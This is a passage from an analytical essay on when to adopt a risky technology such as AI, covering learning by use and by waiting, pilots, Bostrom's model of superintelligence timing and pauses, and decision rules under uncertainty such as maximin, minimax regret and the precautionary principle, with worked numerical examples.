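x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

The draft's version gives five-sixths instead of two-thirds, and adopting that much would be worth 4.5. For reversible adoption, full use is worthwhile up to a harm probability of (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 40 per cent in the example. The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which raises the limit to 67 per cent, but full use would lose 5 on average at a harm probability of 50 per cent. These corrections do not change the direction of Gans's conclusions, and he restates the main one in the abstract of the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025).

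Learning by use can justify adopting a technology that looks bad on average. Suppose the probability of harm is 30 per cent and adoption is reversible. Full use has an expected loss of 2 in the first period, but the regulator then keeps the technology only if it is safe, which gives an expected gain of 7 in the second period and a total of 5. If a study could reveal the harm, waiting for it would be worth 7. The best choice can therefore depend on whether the regulator learns by waiting or by use, even when adoption is reversible.

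A pessimistic regulator has much less room to experiment if adoption is irreversible. In the example, adopting early to learn is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below about 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without learning. The draft puts this limit at 33 per cent.

Gans also found that safeguards can reduce the value of learning. In the reversible case, learning by use adds 6 to the technology's value, raising it from 4 to 10. If safeguards cut the damage from 40 to 20, the technology is worth more overall, but learning adds only 2 because there is less harm to avoid. He favours supporting several ways of building AI at once, so that an alternative is available if the dominant one proves harmful.

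### Learning in both ways

Time and use can both provide information. Suppose adoption in the example is irreversible, and a study that runs alongside it would independently detect half of harmful technologies. The best first-period choice is to adopt one-third, which is worth about 5.33, compared with 5 for adopting nothing and waiting for the study. As the study improves, the best share to adopt falls, and it reaches zero when the study would detect two-thirds of harmful technologies.

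*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a general model of both kinds of learning. The model allows evidence from time and evidence from use to be dependent, since later information can change what earlier results mean. It also allows for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however much people have learned by expanding use. A large, month-long trial could miss such an effect, and so could a small trial that lasts for years.

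Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology itself, given what it has learned so far, and caps expansion at that level. A firm may always go more slowly. They assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to gamble, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains. If even such a firm stays below the cap to wait for news, society benefits from the delay too.

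Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap gives society the best possible guarantee against the least favourable combination of what the firm knows and wants. Under somewhat narrower conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proof does not establish how high the cap should be. That depends on how quickly the regulator expects to learn from time and from use, and Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about this. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the policy still works if waiting gives people time to develop safeguards or laws as well as to learn.

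### Pilots before commitment

In a pilot, people use a technology on a small scale before anyone commits to it fully. In the newspaper commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause in AI development, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

Companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to install AI systems that may soon be out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy a system now, run a pilot or wait. Deployment earns money at once but has an unrecoverable cost, and the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the firm learns how to use AI by running it. A firm that pilots or waits can see how far AI has advanced before deciding whether to deploy.

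A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than it adds to the expected value of the later decision about deployment. In one of Tewari's examples, the firm expects AI to become 1.8 times as capable, and a system installed today would capture only a fifth of the improvement. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If that system would instead capture four-fifths of the improvement, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

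Faster progress can delay commitment here too, because the firm worries about being stuck with an outdated system. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the reason for delay is the risk of disaster. If the firm expects AI to become 2.4 times as capable and its system would still capture only a fifth of the gain, the value of deployment rises to 0.016, but the value of the pilot rises to 0.726.

Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, and he chose the model's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from company data. The model counts only the firm's own gains and losses, and it assumes that what the firm will learn from the pilot is known in advance. It can explain why a company would start small, but it can't show whether a pilot would reveal harm to anyone else.

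### Harms that a pilot cannot reveal

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, studied pilots meant to find such harms. They propose that a regulator either allow the release of an AI system or require a test on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator would approve the system or have it withdrawn. They argue that taxes on harm would work less well because developers may be more optimistic than society about the risks, and a regulator who cannot observe their beliefs does not know how large a tax would be needed to change their decisions. They call such a test "beta testing" or a "sandbox", and regard the AI company Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, "sandbox" instead refers to a ban on the most dangerous uses.

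In their model a test is certain to produce information only if it reaches a minimum size. In the worked example, suppose adoption is irreversible, a pilot that covers a share κ of potential users always reveals the harm, and a smaller one reveals nothing. A pilot of exactly that size is worth 8 − 4κ. If 1 per cent of users are enough, it is worth 7.96, almost as much as when learning comes with time. If half are needed, it is worth 6. Gans's case for adopting two-thirds therefore depends on his assumption that the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to use.

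Detecting a rare harm requires a large pilot. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 users has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing even one case. With 30,000 users the chance is about 95 per cent, provided the injuries are independent and someone traces them to the product.

Some harms arise only when many people use a technology at once. If 1 per cent of investors try an automated adviser, the trial cannot show what happens to prices when most investors have one and all the advisers recommend selling on the same day. Testing a technology on everyone in one town might reveal some of its effects on local life, but not its effects on a national market or election. In the model, the minimum test size for such harms equals the whole population, so a pilot is the same as full release, and its value in the worked example falls to 4.

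Guerreiro and colleagues also allow a technology's short-run and long-run effects to differ. A larger pilot would not help much if the harm takes years to appear, and in their model even an informative test leaves some uncertainty.

A pilot that cannot detect a harm may also make people too confident. Suppose a technology has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, and the regulator believes that a pilot would detect half of all harmful technologies. If the pilot finds nothing, the regulator lowers its estimate to about 18 per cent and releases the technology, since full use is worthwhile below 25 per cent. But if the harm appears only at full scale, the pilot would have found nothing whether or not the technology was harmful. The probability of harm is therefore still 30 per cent, and the release has an expected loss of 2 in every period.

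## What delay costs

While people delay a decision about a new technology, the harms it could prevent go on, as the war did in 1945. The background hazard is the yearly risk of death or disaster that continues during a delay. An analyst can estimate how long to wait by comparing this hazard with the rate at which the technology becomes safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the danger of building AI that far exceeds human abilities with the harm of delaying it. Such a system might kill everyone, but it might also cure the diseases and ageing behind most of the roughly 170,000 deaths each day. Bostrom likens humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His working paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would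 also count everyone who might live later.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

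(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on the assumed gain. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. The calculation also values a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. In Bostrom's later models, people can value a year of life 3 per cent less for each year it lies in the future. At that rate, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years as about 18, so the limit falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

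A choice between now and never also leaves out waiting. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's original assumptions, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years, while waiting about nine years gives 910. A risk well below 97 per cent can therefore be too high to accept today.

### When to stop waiting

If all that matters is reaching a world in which the technology has arrived safely, a simple rule gives the best time to launch. Bostrom credits Binder with a minimal 2021 model of this trade-off.

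Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and suppose that research reduces it at a continuous rate k. After T years the risk is p = p₀e^(−kT). If the background hazard is m, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−mT), so the chance of reaching the far side is

S(T) = e^(−mT)(1 − p₀e^(−kT))

Among those who have survived so far, waiting adds kp a year to the chance of a safe launch. It also costs m(1 − p) a year, because some of those who would have reached the far side die first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as kp is larger than m(1 − p). The two are equal when the risk has fallen to

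p* = m/(m + k)

and the best delay is (1/k) ln(p₀/p*). If the risk is already below p*, there is no reason to wait.

Suppose the initial risk is 30 per cent and k is 20 per cent a year. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant personal hazard of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, so someone concerned with their own survival should want a launch once the risk has fallen to 11 per cent, after about 5 years. For someone concerned with humanity's survival, m is the yearly chance that something else causes human extinction. If m is 0.1 per cent, they should want to wait until the risk is 0.5 per cent, which takes about 20 years.

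| Launch | Chance that a person alive today reaches the far side | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 70% | 70% |
| After 5 years | 79% | 89% |
| After 20 years | 60% | 97% |

Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous the technology is and how quickly it is becoming safer, and still disagree by 15 years about when to launch, because they differ on whose survival to count. A 20-year delay gives a living person a lower chance of surviving than an immediate launch, but it is the best of the three choices for humanity.

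The figures for the background hazard are also open to dispute. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of human extinction, and if it were 1 per cent instead of 0.1, the best delay for humanity would be about 9 years. The personal hazard of 2.5 per cent, which Bostrom uses throughout his timing models, is too high for the near future. At that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough that their risk of dying will stay low for decades. At a hazard of 0.76 per cent the rule gives a delay of about 10 years, or somewhat less if it accounts for today's population ageing.

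The best launch date also differs among people alive today. With the same technology, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait about 7 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, it should favour an earlier date than the average person would choose.

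### How quickly the risk falls

Bostrom's own timing model also counts the years people live before the launch and assumes that life afterwards is long but finite. This makes little difference in the example, where his formula gives a delay of 5.1 years. Some of the delays he calculates, without any discounting of later years, are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
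|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an earlier launch. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during the delay and the launch becomes hardly any safer. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait achieves most of what a long one could. In the earlier example, with an initial risk of 30 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if k is above about 6 per cent a year. The best delay is longest, at about 5 years, when k is about 17 per cent, and falls to 2.5 years when k is 100 per cent.

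Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, even when his other assumptions change. This holds when safety improves quickly. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and halves each year, the best delay stays between 3 and 4 years in all his main variants.

When progress is slow, the best launch date differs between versions of the model. If the same initial risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. If later years are discounted at 3 per cent, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, launching now is again best. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life makes the best wait 4.4 years.

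### When the gain is income

Bostrom's results depend on a large gain in lifespan. If a technology mainly makes people richer, the risk worth taking depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, Jones found that the best choice is highly sensitive to how quickly that value falls.

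A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The planner wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by u(c), the welfare of a year of life at the level of consumption c reached when the AI is switched off. The planner should stop when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = 10

The planner should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level, equals the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk. There is a point to stop because people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth as they get richer. Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk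 of 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

In Jones's model, the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because extra years of life keep their value as people become richer, while extra consumption loses value. Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk therefore depends largely on the medical benefits he assumes.

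### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system but before they deploy it widely, since researchers can then study the real system and use it to help. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent for the year after that. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent from then on. On these assumptions, a pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk almost in half.

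In the scenario where the system is ready now and progress slows to 5 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20 or 50 per cent. A developer who followed the model would then launch a system with about a 10 or 26 per cent chance of killing everyone, respectively. The pause ends when research slows down, because slower progress raises p*, the risk below which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

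Bostrom also considers speeding up the work that leads to the system. Suppose developers would normally take five years to build it, with the risk falling by 5 per cent a year during that time. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best course in the model is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. If the risk is 80 per cent, the best course is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. Bostrom's overall advice is to develop the system quickly and then take time before deploying it.

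This advice depends on a burst of safety progress late in development, which Bostrom assumes rather than estimates from data. Without it, one of his main reasons for hurrying towards the capability would disappear. The advice also depends on the developers being able to stop in time. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife.

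### When a pause does harm

Bostrom describes several ways a pause could make matters worse. A pause that comes too early may use up public support, leaving people less willing to pause later, when researchers could learn more. If the authorities cannot enforce a pause, the work may move underground or to less careful developers. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, with less public oversight.

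A pause that covers only part of AI development can also increase risk. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains new models, AI may advance abruptly once the pause ends, and society will have had no chance to adapt to intermediate systems. During the pause, people also remain exposed to weapons and other dangers that better AI might have helped them defend against. In Bostrom's model, with an initial risk of 20 per cent and a system that is ready now, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to about 7 months if the background hazard doubles when near-superintelligent systems appear.

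A temporary pause could also become permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and a later generation may find its own reasons for delay. The stopping rule would prevent this if people followed it, because it sets a level of risk at which to launch rather than a number of years to wait. As long as research kept reducing the risk, a later generation facing the same background hazard would launch at the same level.

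Bostrom thinks a pause is less likely to cause these harms if the leading developer takes it by using up some of its lead, since such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his models.

### Objections and answers

Medicine could extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would justify a longer delay. He calculates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 per cent within five years, 50 years of further safety research would carry no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. He also models a fall in mortality to the level he expects from superintelligence. With a system that is ready now and an initial risk of 80 per cent, the best pause then rises from 6.3 to 18 years, or to 34 if people discount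 the future at 1.5 per cent instead of 3. But he does not estimate how likely such medical progress is. He leaves it out of his main results, so they overstate the harm of waiting if it is at all likely.

A more basic objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even a very long delay can be justified if it reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). But an impersonal view can also favour speed. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, faster growth shortens the period in which societies can build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster.

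Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give people who may never exist. A delay of several years changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born. On a narrow person-affecting view, a delay cannot wrong these people by giving them a worse life, because without it they would not have existed. By the same reasoning, someone may create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, philosophers long regarded this implication as the most serious objection to such views. A growing number now accept it, while others have developed wider person-affecting views that avoid it.

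In the comments on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on very small chances of immortality. Another replied that most people's behaviour, including how they save and how many children they have, shows much more concern for the living than for distant descendants. Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. In the stopping-rule example, a mixed view that gives equal weight to a living person's chance of reaching the far side and to humanity's leads to a delay of about 8 years, compared with 5 years if only the person's chance counts and 20 if only humanity's does.

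The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. He suspects that the average person, if asked, would say they'd accept less than a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom's allowance for caution is mild. It is based on estimates from health economics of how people value additional years of life. Someone with those preferences would refuse a gamble with equal chances of doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. But if they did not discount later years, they would accept a 93 per cent chance of immediate death for the prospect of 1,400 years instead of 40.

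Many people also want their children to live long lives. Bostrom replies that others want more time for their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out. This argument applies only to relatives who are already alive. He accepts that a wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis, which he has postponed and says he may never write. Häggström considers the postponement irresponsible, because policymakers may act on the half that Bostrom has published.

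Häggström also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom writes in his paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When a reader complained that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. He added that, in practice, the process that determines when superintelligence arrives is unlikely to be fully legitimate.

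## Choosing without agreed probabilities

Every calculation so far has started from a probability of harm, such as the 20 per cent in the worked example or the initial risks in Bostrom's tables. For a new technology, there may be no defensible number. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) sees no good basis for putting the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within the next 50 years at 10 per cent rather than 20, 40 or 60. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which can lead to different choices from the same facts.

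### One decision under several rules

Suppose a developer can deploy a technology fully, deploy it in stages or hold it back. The technology may be safe, visibly harmful or secretly harmful. Visible harm appears early enough for a developer who started small to correct it and still make a modest gain. Secret harm builds up before anyone notices. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are:

| | Safe | Visibly harmful | Secretly harmful |
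|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 100 | −50 | −200 |
| Staged deployment | 70 | 20 | −80 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the developer looks only at the worst outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, in 1951. An option's regret in a given state is how much worse its result is than the best option's result in that state. If the technology turns out to be safe, a developer who held back has a regret of 100 and one who deployed in stages has a regret of 30. Under this rule, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

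A third approach, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason, gives every state equal weight and compares the options' average results. The last row below shows the averages under an optimistic forecast of 90 per cent safe, 5 per cent visibly harmful and 5 per cent secretly harmful.

| Rule | Full | Staged | Holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −200 | −80 | 0 | Hold back |
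| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 200 | 80 | 100 | Stages |
| Equal weights (average payoff) | −50 | 3.3 | 0 | Stages |
| Optimistic forecast (average payoff) | 77.5 | 60 | 0 | Full |

### A range of probabilities

People who cannot agree on one probability may still agree on a range. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave the standard rule for this case. Let C be the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker takes seriously, and let u be the value of an outcome. The value of an option f is its lowest average over that set:

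V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The decision-maker then takes the option with the highest V. If C contains a single distribution, this rule is ordinary expected-value maximization. If C contains every possible distribution, the rule is the same as maximin.

The effect is easier to see with the visibly harmful state left out. Let q be the probability of secret harm. The average payoffs are then:

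- Full deployment: 100 − 300q
- Staged deployment: 70 − 150q
- Holding back: 0

Full deployment is best if q is below 0.2, staged deployment if q is between 0.2 and about 0.47, and holding back if q is higher.

The averages for full and staged deployment both fall as q rises, so under maxmin expected utility only the highest estimate in the range matters. If estimates run from 5 to 15 per cent, the developer deploys fully. If they run from 5 to 30 per cent, the developer deploys in stages, and if one more expert says 60 per cent, the developer holds back. Under this rule, the dispute shifts from the probability itself to whose estimates belong in the range.

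No special rule is necessary when the same option is best on every estimate. If every estimate lies between 25 and 40 per cent, for example, staged deployment is best on all of them. Sunstein recommends a similar method, breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it even if it doesn't know where in that range they lie.

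Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also fits a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite. A cautious person with a range of probabilities can hold both, because the chance of red alone could be zero, while the chance of red or yellow is exactly two-thirds.

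### Asking where a choice fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues set out a different approach, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst starts by looking for conditions in which a proposed choice does badly, rather than by asking which forecast is right. The analyst then asks whether those conditions are plausible and whether a better plan would still work under them.

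In the two-state example, staged deployment is better than holding back unless q is above about 0.47. Two people who put q at 0.05 and 0.4 can therefore agree not to hold back, and need only decide whether to deploy fully or in stages. They can also improve the plan, for example through closer monitoring. If that cut the loss from secret harm under staged deployment from 80 to 40, staged deployment would be the best option for any q between about 0.16 and 0.64.

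Real problems have too many variables to solve by hand, so analysts run a computer model through thousands of scenarios. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, explains the method with the board game Othello. A player can try a general strategy in a very large number of simulated games and identify the kinds of position in which it does badly, such as the endgame. A plan based on the opponent's most likely moves, by contrast, would become useless at the first unexpected move. Analysts can use statistical techniques to find these clusters of failures, then agree on signposts, which are warning signs that trigger a prepared change of plan.

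The method still requires judgement about likelihood. Across all combinations of probabilities for the three states in the original table, staged deployment is best in about 51 per cent, holding back in 43 per cent and full deployment in 6 per cent, which includes the optimistic forecast. These shares measure how many forecasts favour each option, not how believable the forecasts are. Choosing the option with the largest share would bring back equal weights, applied to forecasts instead of states.

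The proposal suggests that a consultancy or software project could adapt such computational modelling for think tanks. Its author had not seen anyone use it in AI governance. The proposal also warns that think tanks sharing one model might all fail in the same situation, and that a signpost might appear too late to act on if governments or companies kept developments secret.

Researchers at RAND have instead used exercises with human players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acting as a committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response. RAND's Rich Girven describes such simulations as a way to test assumptions and design measures that hold up under uncertainty. Four runs of one scenario can reveal something planners have overlooked, but they cover far fewer possibilities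 than a computer model.

### When one remote state decides

Maximin ignores everything except the worst outcomes. In the table, the developer would hold back even if full deployment of a safe technology were worth a million instead of 100. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A regulator who followed maximin would ban it, because the worst outcome of allowing it is worse than the worst outcome of a ban.

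Adding a single state can also reverse the choice, however unlikely that state is, as long as it is considered possible. Suppose someone adds an epidemic that only this technology could stop. Holding back then yields −300 in that state, while both kinds of deployment do at least as well there as they do if the technology is secretly harmful. The worst outcomes are now −200, −80 and −300, so the developer deploys in stages.

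Economists make this objection by arguing that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects that argument because it assumes that the decision-maker knows the probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for cases where they are unknown. Milton Friedman held that economists can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that one could also infer such probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, and that this would not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. He accepts, however, that regulators usually know something about the odds.

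The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin for a narrower set of cases, building on conditions that John Rawls proposed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The threat must also be credible, which would exclude a far-fetched epidemic. In the table, these conditions hold only if a gain of 70 or 100 matters little and a loss of 80 is intolerable.

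Sunstein objects that the rule is then close to trivial, since almost anyone would give up very little to avoid a catastrophe. In most real disputes, precaution is expensive. A society that spent whatever it took to eliminate one potential catastrophe might have nothing left to address a hazard with a 90 per cent chance of doing serious harm. He recommends comparing how much worse the worst case is with how much people would lose by avoiding it. That comparison requires no probabilities, but it requires a rough idea of the size of each gain and loss.

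### What is on the list

If every state gets equal weight, the best choice depends on how someone divides the future into states. With three states, staged deployment has the highest average payoff, 3.3. Without the visibly harmful state, its average falls to −5 and the developer should hold back. Sunstein makes the related objection that equal weighting is arbitrary, because not knowing the probabilities gives no reason to believe they are equal.

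Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose a regulator rules out full deployment, which the developer was not going to choose anyway. The best available payoffs in the three states are now 70, 20 and 0. Staged deployment still has a largest regret of 80, but the largest regret of holding back falls from 100 to 70, so the developer switches to holding back. Someone who controls the agenda could exploit this by adding a reckless proposal to make a moderate one more attractive.

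Defenders of minimax regret can reply that regret ought to change with the options, because a missed opportunity is a loss only if it was available. They also value the rule because it gives weight to benefits that maximin neglects. These are reasons to care about regret, but they don't prevent someone from manipulating a committee's choice by adding options that aren't genuine. The committee would have to decide which options are genuine before calculating regret.

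### Refusing free information

In the earlier calculation of quasi-option value, free information could never make a decision-maker worse off. Under maxmin expected utility it can seem to.

Suppose the developer in the table knows that the probability of secret harm is 30 per cent. The probability that the technology is safe could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, and visible harm accounts for the rest. Across this range, the lowest average is 5 for staged deployment, −50 for full deployment and 0 for holding back, so the developer plans to deploy in stages.

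Now someone offers a free test that shows whether the technology is visibly harmful. If it is, the developer deploys in stages and gets 20. If it is not, the probability of secret harm rises to between 30 and 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, staged deployment averages −5, so the developer holds back.

The developer abandons the plan after a result that sounds like good news. Before the test, if the technology was unlikely to be safe, visible harm had to be likely, and staged deployment yields 20 if visible harm occurs. The result rules out visible harm, but the technology may still be unlikely to be safe. Judged before the test, taking it and acting on the result has a lowest average of 0, because visible harm may have no chance of occurring. Deploying in stages without the test has a lowest average of 5, so a developer who foresees the change of mind will refuse the test.

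Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the urn to make the same argument. Someone who plans to bet on "red or yellow" and then learns that the ball is not yellow will switch from red to black. They think a statistician who preferred not to look at the data should be embarrassed, and conclude that such preferences are mistakes rather than rational responses to uncertainty. In their view, people carry over a habit that makes sense when an opponent can rig the odds.

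Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), replied that the decision-maker refuses information in order to keep to a plan, not to avoid information as such. If the developer could commit to staged deployment whatever the test showed, taking the test would do no harm. He argues that a theory can fully keep only two of three things: the freedom to represent any attitude to uncertainty, loyalty to earlier plans, and choices that depend only on what can still happen. He thinks the choice of which to give up is a matter of taste.

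Each solution has a drawback. A developer who commits in advance may have to go ahead even when applying the rule again would favour stopping. Some theorists have people stick to their plans by letting them discard the probabilities that would change their minds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that someone who does this may bet differently on the same evidence depending on how much money they have already spent. For a committee that reviews a deployment after every test, the practical lesson is to decide beforehand how it will respond to each possible result.

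### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle entered environmental law in response to officials who delayed action until scientists had proved harm, as many did with asbestos. The version in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, the work of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures even where nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity.

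For the developer in the table, the Rio wording removes one excuse for ignoring secret harm but does not settle what to do. The Wingspread wording suggests holding back until the developer can show that the technology is safe.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle is useless because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. If the technology is a medicine, using it may harm patients and withholding it may leave them to die. In his view, the principle still seems to give guidance because, for psychological reasons, people look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, tend to trust nature more than new inventions, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and overlook the side effects of regulation.

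This criticism is much weaker against the Rio version, which covers only serious or irreversible threats and calls for measures that are worth their cost. Other defenders replace the slogan with an exact rule, but they disagree about which one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though it would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would work, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die either way. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours treating the lake. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret and want precaution to give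 weight to forgone benefits.

The same disagreement appears in recent work on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle could require governments to regulate AI because scientists have not settled whether it threatens humanity's existence. Opponents cite the same lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) proposes that policymakers have the means to act early and adjust their measures as conditions change, so that they don't have to choose permanently between a ban and no regulation.

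Sunstein's own position on AI is between the two camps. He warns that eliminating every worst case would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if they later prove excessive, when catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### Outcomes that no table can list

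All the calculations above assume that someone has written down every state that matters. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor toxic. A table from that time might have had columns for fire and poisoning, but it would have had none for damage to the ozone layer, a danger that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified in 1974.

Decision theorists call this situation ignorance, as distinct from uncertainty about known outcomes. Adding a column headed "something else" to the payoff table would not help, because nobody could fill in the payoffs. More computing power would not help either, because a simulation only combines the factors its builders thought to include. Nassim Taleb and colleagues, whom Sunstein cites, warn that a technology may carry hidden risks even if no harm has been observed.

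One reason to wait is that study can turn ignorance into uncertainty, and uncertainty into measurable risk. But Sunstein points out that officials who lack the information to judge a technology usually cannot calculate the costs and benefits of delay either. Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct is more useful here, because a developer can often tell which deployments it could stop without knowing what might go wrong. This favours deploying in stages rather than all at once, if the developer can really stop between them. It helps less with deciding whether to start, since holding back may also have consequences that nobody has thought of.

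## Tests that could themselves cause the disaster

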